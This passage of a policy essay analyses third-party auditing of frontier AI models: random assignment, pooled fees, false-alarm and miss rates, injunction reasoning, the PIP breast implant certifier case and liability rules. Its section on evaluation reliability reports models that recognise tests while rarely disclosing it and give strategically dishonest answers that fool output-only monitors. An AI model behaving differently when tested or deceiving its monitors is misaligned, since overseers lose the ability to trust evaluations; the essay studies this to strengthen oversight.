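Random assignment does the most to stop auditor shopping, but it is unusual. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors. Dodd-Frank called only for a study of whether a public or private body should assign agencies to rate complex securities (U.S. Code, 2010). For frontier AI, the pool of evaluators is small and specialised, so a random draw could send a biology group to assess cyberattacks. An evaluator also needs weeks to learn how a company's systems work. Drawing from a short list for each subject and keeping the evaluator for two or three years would avoid most of the mismatches and lost time. The developer could object to a real conflict of interest but not choose the replacement.

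Pooled funding removes the developer's control over the fee, but it wouldn't achieve much alone, since a developer that still picked the auditor could reward a friendly one with other work. The fee also has to be high enough. Gujarat's central fee was nearly double what plants had been paying, because the old price didn't cover an honest audit. If a legislature underfunded the pool, auditors could again produce cheap reports, even without corruption. A levy on developers, based on the cost of the work, seems safer than an annual appropriation.

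Unlike either of these, compulsory access is aimed at developers that hide evidence. The calculation at the start of this section suggests that the FRONTIER Act's fine of up to $1 million a day for refusing access may be too small for a company that earns billions from a model, if a finding can halt sales and the auditor is unlikely to notice what is missing. Access rights also cover only what the auditor thinks to ask for, so a right to talk to employees the company hasn't chosen may be more useful than a larger fine.

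Fathom relies most on licence revocation, the remedy with the weakest record. Gujarat's old rules already let the regulator strike off auditors who filed false reports, and they barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three consecutive years. Neither rule prevented the 29%. The regulator rarely had a second measurement to compare with the first, so it had little chance of proving a report false. Repeating a random share of an AI evaluator's tests would supply that evidence long before a catastrophe revealed the problem.

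There may also be too few evaluators to replace a poor one. The SEC started with three recognised rating agencies in 1975 and added four over the next 25 years, but mergers brought the total back to the original three. A government with only three qualified AI evaluators would be reluctant to disqualify one, and the evaluators would know it. It could more easily cut an evaluator's pay or assignments after a run of poor checks.

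## Who pays when the auditor is wrong

Random assignment and spot checks can make auditors more honest, but an honest auditor will still sometimes be wrong. A false alarm is an adverse finding about a model that is in fact acceptable, and a miss is a favourable finding about one that isn't. A developer that recognises a false alarm can ignore it if the finding is only advice, but has to stop and absorb the loss if the finding is binding. Developers can therefore object that binding decisions make them bear losses caused by auditors' mistakes.

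A developer can also ignore correct advice, and then the people its model harms bear most of the loss.

### One auditor and a thousand models

Suppose 5% of the models that reach an auditor are unsafe. The auditor misses 30% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. For every 1,000 models, the results are:

| | Auditor flags | Auditor clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe models | 35 | 15 | 50 |
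| Safe models | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 130 | 870 | 1,000 |

About 73% of the adverse findings (95 of 130) are false alarms, even though the auditor correctly clears nine in ten safe models. Safe models far outnumber unsafe ones, so even a small error rate on them produces many false alarms.

An auditor whose warnings are wrong almost three times out of four may still merit the power to give orders, depending on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose releasing an unsafe model does 1,000 units of harm, while needlessly halting a safe one does 50, equal to two and a half weeks of the developer's earnings in the 26-week example. Obeying an adverse finding is then well worthwhile, because it prevents an expected 269 units of harm (about 27% of 1,000) and causes an expected 37 (about 73% of 50).

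The developer may bear only a tenth of the harm, through lawsuits and lost customers. It would then expect following the auditor's finding to save it 27 and cost it 37, so it would ignore the finding even if it fully understood and believed the evidence.

If an unsafe release does only 100 units of harm in total, obeying an order prevents 27 units of harm to society but causes 37, so the developers' objection holds.

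### The general condition

Let *p* be the share of models that are unsafe, *m* the auditor's miss rate, *f* its false-alarm rate, *H* the harm from an unsafe release and *C* the cost of a needless halt. Obeying adverse findings benefits society when

*p*(1 − *m*)*H* > (1 − *p*)*fC*

The left side is the harm that obedience prevents per model audited, and the right side is what it wastes. With the numbers above, *H* has to exceed about 2.7 times *C*, or about 136. For a developer that bears a share *s* of the harm, *sH* replaces *H*. If *s* is one tenth, the developer obeys voluntarily only if *H* exceeds 1,357.

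A binding order improves the outcome between 136 and 1,357. Below 136, the order is a mistake on average, and above 1,357 the developer should stop without one. But a developer might still prefer to gamble above the upper limit, because a company can't pay out more than it owns, and so bears a smaller share of the harm as the harm grows towards a catastrophe.

Instead of making the finding binding, a legislature could also raise the share of the harm that the developer must pay for. Above about 14%, this developer would follow the advice out of self-interest. This approach works well for moderate harms that a court can trace to one company, but poorly for disasters that would bankrupt it.

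The condition depends heavily on the proportion of models that are unsafe. If only 1% are, 93% of adverse findings are false alarms, and the harm has to be 14 times the cost of a halt to justify an order. If 20% are, an order is justified even when the harm is a little smaller than the cost of the halt. This also affects which models a law should cover. An auditor that examines every minor update will probably see a smaller proportion of unsafe models than one that examines only new flagships, so a larger proportion of its adverse findings will be false alarms.

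Longer halts need more justification. A needless halt that lasts the full 45 days of a provisional order costs about 129, so the harm would have to exceed about 350 to justify a halt of that length.

### A developer that knows better

So far the developer has known only what the auditor found. In practice its engineers know the model much better than the auditor does, and they can investigate a possible fault once the auditor has pointed it out. Suppose they can tell for certain which of the 130 adverse findings are right. A developer that bears a tenth of the harm would lose 100 by releasing a model it knew to be unsafe and 50 by halting it, so it would halt the 35 unsafe models and release the 95 safe ones. Advice would then prevent as much harm as an order, without the 4,750 units that would be lost by halting safe models.

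But if the engineers are right only 80% of the time, they correctly dismiss 76 false alarms, which saves 3,800, and wrongly dismiss seven correct findings, which costs 7,000. Orders then do better than advice. With these numbers, the engineers have to be right more than 88% of the time for advice to do better. They also work for a company that loses money whenever they agree with the auditor, so they may well err on the side of release.

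The developer's private information favors advisory findings over binding ones only to the extent that the developer can't share it. If the engineers can demonstrate that a finding is wrong, they can show their evidence to the auditor or whoever reviews the order. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to give companies a structured opportunity to correct factual errors, without letting them influence the conclusions. This would remove some false alarms with little effort, whether the findings were binding or advisory.

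### How judges weigh the same mistakes

Courts face a similar choice when someone asks for a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until a trial can settle the dispute. The judge has to act on incomplete evidence, and either answer could be wrong. In a 1978 article, the legal scholar John Leubsdorf argued that the judge should choose the course likely to cause the least irreparable loss of legal rights through error. Posner (1986), in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, expressed much the same idea as a formula. Posner, a federal appeals judge, wrote that a court should grant the injunction only if

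*P* × *H*p > (1 − *P*) × *H*d

Here *P* is the probability that the plaintiff will win at trial, *H*p is the harm to the plaintiff if the judge wrongly refuses the order, and *H*d is the harm to the defendant if the judge wrongly grants it. If *P* is the 27% chance that the auditor is right, the formula compares 269 with 37, as above. By this reasoning, a decision-maker can justifiably stop a model that is probably safe.

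Posner allowed harm to third parties to count on either side, which matters for AI because most victims of an unsafe model would be neither its developer nor its auditor. The formula includes only harm that a payment after the trial can't repair. In the case Posner was deciding, a supplier of surgical staplers that was close to bankruptcy had cut off its distributor, so the distributor might have won its claim and collected little. A developer too small to pay for the damage its model could do is in much the same position, which strengthens the case for stopping it beforehand.

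In the opinion, Posner presents the formula as an aid to thought and admits that judges usually can't put numbers into it. Nobody measured the distributor's likely loss, and estimates of the unsold stock at risk ran from $10 million to almost $30 million. Mullenix, in *Burying (With Kindness) the Felicific Calculus of Civil Procedure*, called Posner's efforts "an abomination in theory and practice" and urged lawyers to resist further attempts to quantify civil procedure.

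That objection has some force for AI, where an official could get any answer by choosing the estimate of harm. The formula is still useful for finding where people disagree. A developer who says that the auditor's warnings are usually false and an official who says that the model must stop may both be right.

### How reliable are AI evaluations?

The error rates in the example are invented, because nobody has published a rate for external auditors' overall verdicts on frontier models. Counting misses would require finding out later that models the auditor had cleared were unsafe, and the worst outcomes are too rare to provide a count. An auditor's false alarms are also hard to count, because someone would have to establish that a halted model was safe. The share of frontier models that are unsafe is also unknown.

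Researchers have measured errors in smaller parts of an audit. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) uses an automated evaluator to judge whether a model's answer to an adversarial prompt is hazardous. The evaluator passed 16.4% of hazardous answers and flagged 37.9% of safe ones, because its designers accepted more false alarms to reduce misses. Trained human annotators also disagree about such answers, especially when a model gives them in code or as a story, so the reference labels are uncertain too.

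If an auditor judged whole models with those error rates and 5% were unsafe, about 90% of adverse findings would be false alarms. An order to halt a model would be worthwhile only if the harm exceeded 8.6 times the cost of a halt. These figures are only illustrative, because an auditor looks at thousands of answers before judging a model unsafe, and some of the errors will cancel out. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* warns against treating a model's rate of unsafe answers as precise, but considers its evaluator stable enough to compare models with a fixed reference. An order based on such a comparison therefore seems easier to defend than one based on an absolute percentage.

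But errors that all run in one direction don't cancel out. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) applied four automatic evaluators to the same 2,160 attempts by AI agents at benchmark tasks and compared their verdicts with human labels. One model used as a judge mostly erred by passing bad work. A stronger judge became too strict after the researchers gave it the policy document that the agents were supposed to follow. None of the evaluators beat a simple baseline at judging whether agents had complied with the policy. But a rule-based check that used no AI model found all 11 cases in which an agent had committed to an action too early. Auditors may be much more reliable on narrow, well-defined faults than on general compliance, and a law could give findings of such faults more force.

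An evaluator can also influence its error rates through its choice of scoring threshold. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports preliminary false-positive and false-negative rates separately for each type of harm and each model, based on 600 human-labelled answers and a particular threshold. A lower or higher threshold would reduce one kind of error and increase the other, so an auditor that reports only its false-positive rate gives an incomplete account of its errors.

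Good test scores may also be a poor guide to ordinary use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR, in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, that it was very difficult to make results informative outside the settings of the test. Evaluators are often short of time. SecureBio agreed to five business days with OpenAI's Astra model before release and got four, even after reducing the scope of its work. According to a voluntary industry standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

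Brundage and colleagues warn that even an accurate verdict can become misleading within days or weeks if the developer changes the model or its software.

Models that recognise tests create a more awkward problem. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, an earlier Claude model, correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, according to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*. Its predecessor had identified 72% and disclosed its awareness more often. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) cites research in which models gave strategically dishonest answers that fooled every jailbreak monitor relying on outputs alone.

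If a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, the auditor will probably miss the problem. Repeating the test may not reveal the error, because the model may recognise it again. Adverse findings are less affected, since a safeguard that fails during a test has still failed. Test awareness is therefore a stronger reason to distrust binding approvals than binding halts.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) argues that evaluations are still informative and that the useful question is which claims they establish. Mallen, for example, thought there was fairly strong evidence that current AIs don't game their tasks in pursuit of a very long-term goal, although he doubted how far particular test results generalise.

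Regulators could also learn more about the faults auditors miss. UK AISI tested a monitor that detects cheating by models on cases people had already identified by hand, which gave it an estimate of how much cheating the monitor missed. It treats the amount it detects as a lower bound. A regulator could similarly test auditors by giving them models with planted faults. This would measure only how well auditors find faults that someone knows how to plant, but it would be better than using an invented figure of 30%.

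Any such figure would need regular updating, because auditing may get harder. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* draws on 25 interviews with experts to examine how advances in AI could weaken oversight. Comparing auditors would also be difficult at first. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) points out that AI auditing lacks the standard tools and metrics of older fields, and that developers often treat thorough documentation as optional.

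### A certified product that was unsafe

A developer hurt by an auditor's false alarm has lawyers and a strong motive to complain, but people hurt by a problem the auditor missed may not find out for years, and by then the developer may be unable to pay them. Women with breast implants made by Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, learned of the problem years later, and the company could not pay them.

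Under European law, the French breast implant maker PIP needed a certificate from a notified body before it could use the CE mark, which shows compliance with EU rules. PIP hired the German company TÜV Rheinland, which approved its quality system in 1997 and renewed the approval three times. From October 2002, PIP filled implants with a cheaper industrial silicone gel instead of the approved one. French inspectors discovered this in March 2010, and PIP went into liquidation the same month. The French health ministry advised women to have the implants removed.

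PIP's insurer had capped its cover at €3 million, or about €460 per victim, according to *Responsabilité de l'Etat et dispositifs médicaux*. Many women and distributors turned to TÜV for compensation.

A court in Toulon held TÜV liable in 2013. An appeal court reversed that judgment two years later. Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015) reported that the reversal meant hundreds of women would have to repay damages they had received. In 2018 France's highest civil court annulled the reversal and sent the case to Paris, according to the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021).

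The central dispute was how thoroughly a certifier must check. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2017 that a notified body has no general duty to make unannounced visits, test the products or read the manufacturer's business records. But if there are signs that a product may not comply, it must take all the steps necessary to do its job.

Signs of the fraud at PIP were visible, according to the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a judgment in a separate case with more than 8,500 parties. In 2004 PIP made about 20,000 implants but bought none of the approved gel. It hid its purchases of unapproved gel but didn't falsify its records for the approved gel. TÜV's auditors acknowledged checking the purchasing department, where the discrepancy was visible. Employees hid the unapproved gel only after learning that an audit was coming, so an unannounced visit would have exposed the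 fraud. The court upheld the finding that TÜV had breached its duties of control, prudence and vigilance.

The higher court also annulled the part of the decision that made TÜV pay for all the damage since April 2001. The fraud did not begin until late 2002, and the lower court had said that TÜV should have noticed the discrepancy at an audit in November 2004. A certifier may therefore owe nothing to people harmed before a careful auditor would have caught the fault, even if it certified the product throughout.

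TÜV Rheinland has a reasonable defence. In *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), the company says that PIP deceived it with extensive false documentation and that its job was to verify procedures, not to test finished implants. Criminal courts found that TÜV was a victim of PIP's fraud, but the civil courts held that a victim of fraud could also have been careless.

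The highest court returned to the litigation in 2024, and *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, 2025) cites two more rulings that a certifier can be liable. On 29 January 2026, nearly 16 years after the inspectors discovered the fraud, the Toulon court ordered TÜV to pay final compensation of €6,000 to €47,000 each to 371 women, most of them British. Their lawyer said this was the first in a series of decisions expected over the next two years (Swissinfo, *Tribunal francés dicta indemnizaciones para 371 mujeres por implantes mamarios defectuosos*).

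An auditor of AI developers could find a similar mismatch between records, for example if a company reports one training run but has used enough computing power for three. The French rule would sensibly require the auditor to investigate. But PIP's approved gel had a name and a purchase record that an auditor could check, whereas experts may disagree about whether an odd test result from an AI model is a warning sign at all. A court could still decide years later that it was an obvious one.

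### What an audit is worth to a defendant

PIP's certificate let it sell implants but didn't protect it from its victims' legal claims. A legislature could go further and make an auditor's approval a defence in court, so that people injured by a fault the auditor missed would have no claim against the developer. In the example, people harmed by the 15 unsafe models the auditor cleared would bear up to 15,000 units of harm unless they could recover damages from the auditor. The developer would also have little financial reason to look for faults its auditor had overlooked.

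California weakened its planned legal protection for certified developers in stages, as the versions of the bill in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. The bill first offered them a defence, then only a rebuttable presumption that they had taken reasonable care, so an injured person could still win by proving otherwise. Under the law Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, an audit performed to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm.

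According to a law firm's guide on Mondaq, the meaning of that phrase is unclear, but courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. The wording could also help the injured person, because it refers only to an audit having taken place, not to its result. If a developer commissioned an audit, received an adverse finding and released the model anyway, a lawyer for the victims would regard the audit as relevant.

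This seems a better rule than either of the earlier versions. A careful developer gets some credit for submitting to an audit, and the victim doesn't automatically bear the loss when the auditor is wrong. But nobody can yet say how much credit a voluntary audit earns, which weakens the incentive to pay for one. The law also doesn't settle what the auditor owes when it misses a problem.

### Asking for more proof

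One way to protect developers is to require stronger evidence for more expensive sanctions. By the reasoning above, a sanction is justified when the probability that the model is unsafe exceeds *C* divided by *C* + *H*. If the possible harm *H* is 1,000, a repair order with a cost *C* of 5 is justified when that probability exceeds about 0.5%. The threshold rises to about 5% for a halt that costs 50 and 33% for a withdrawal that costs 500. The auditor in the example, whose adverse findings are right 27% of the time, could justify the repair and the halt but not the withdrawal.

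However, an auditor who needs more proof will miss more unsafe models. Suppose a stricter standard of proof halves the false-alarm rate to 5% but raises the miss rate from 30% to 50%. For every 1,000 models, developers would save 2,375 units, and the public would suffer another 10,000 units of harm. Better evidence can reduce both errors, but collecting it takes time, and the model may be on sale while the auditor works. The rule would also give the most protection to developers with the most valuable models, which may be able to do the most harm.

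### Adding a second auditor

A second opinion can reduce either kind of error, depending on what happens when the auditors disagree. The costs in the table are for 1,000 models and exclude the auditors' fees. They assume that the two auditors are equally good and make mistakes independently.

| Rule | Unsafe models released | Safe models halted | Total cost if harm is 1,000 | Total cost if harm is 100 |
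|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release everything | 50 | 0 | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| Obey one auditor | 15 | 95 | 19,750 | 6,250 |
| Halt only if both object | 25.5 | 9.5 | 25,975 | 3,025 |
| Halt if either objects | 4.5 | 180.5 | 13,525 | 9,475 |

When the potential harm is great, the second auditor should be able to raise an alarm that the first one missed. In these cases, letting the second auditor veto the first one's alarm, as developers would naturally prefer, gives a worse result than relying on one auditor. For smaller harms, the veto is the best of the four rules, and it can make binding decisions worthwhile even in the case where obeying one auditor produced a net loss.

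Real auditors' mistakes overlap, so these figures are too optimistic. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) examined whether medical AI systems avoided committing to an answer when they lacked important information. They failed between about one time in 12 and one in three, depending on the system, the type of input and the judge. All four AI judges were more lenient than the stricter of the independent clinicians.

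Combining the judges had little or no advantage over using the best one alone. When an answer needed only two of the four votes to pass, the panel agreed with the strict clinician no better than the worst single judge did. Requiring all four votes roughly halved the lenient mistakes, but the best single judge achieved about the same reduction. Four judges with independent errors should have done much better. Two AI auditors who use similar tests, or rely on the same model to grade them, could likewise agree and both be wrong.

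A second audit also takes time and qualified people, who are already scarce. For a model due out next week, a second auditor would probably have to start at the same time as the first.

### Compensating developers for false alarms

Compensation answers the developers' objection most directly. In the example, false alarms cost 4,750 units for every 1,000 models. A levy of 4.75 units on each model would cover this cost, and developers would in effect insure one another against the auditor's mistakes.

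The fund would need a way to determine which halts were mistaken. If it paid only after a developer proved that its model had been safe, the developer might wait years or never be able to prove it. If it paid whenever a reviewer lifted an order, it would sometimes compensate a developer whose model was unsafe but whose danger was hard to prove. Lost earnings are also hard to establish for a new product, and the developer has an incentive to overstate them.

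An agency that compensated developers from its own budget would pay about 37 units on average for each halt and receive nothing for the harm it prevented, so it might stop issuing justified orders. Courts often require a party seeking an injunction to post a bond, and the distributor in Posner's case posted $5 million. The bond capped what the supplier could recover, and the supplier would still have had to prove its loss. Few non-profit evaluators could post a bond large enough for a frontier model. A levy on developers avoids both problems, but it makes careful companies pay for halts that other companies' careless documentation may have caused.

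### Making the auditor pay

Liability gives an auditor a reason to be careful, but that reason can easily be too strong. An auditor that pays only for misses does best by condemning every doubtful model, while one that pays only for false alarms does best by approving nearly everything. Charging for both in proportion to the harm would fix this in theory. But in the example, the auditor would then owe an average of 15 units per audit for misses and 4.75 for false alarms, and a single miss could bankrupt it long before it had collected enough fees to cover the risk.

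Langenbucher argues against strict liability, which would make AI auditors pay for problems they missed even if they had been careful. Concepts such as fairness and explainability have no settled definition, so auditors can't know what a court will later expect of them. The public may also assume that a certificate covers far more than the auditor examined. Auditors facing lawsuits they can't reasonably defend against would tend to monitor too much. Langenbucher would rather require them to disclose their methods and standards and to meet rules on competence and independence.

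The French courts' approach is more moderate because it makes the certifier pay only when it was careless, not every time it missed a problem. But this works well only where people broadly agree on what a careful auditor does, and they don't yet agree on that for AI.

Immunity would let small evaluators publish adverse findings without fearing a ruinous lawsuit from a developer. Blanket immunity, however, would also protect an auditor who ignored a discrepancy as plain as PIP's. Brundage and colleagues propose a narrower safe harbour for auditors and researchers who act in good faith and follow established best practices, and they want it to leave no liability gap. That is difficult because an auditor can follow every accepted practice and still clear a model that later hurts people, and someone else then has to compensate them. The developer is the obvious candidate, with compulsory insurance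 in case it cannot pay. But a low coverage limit would leave victims little better off than PIP's victims were, and insurers would have to price the cover without knowing how often auditors are wrong.
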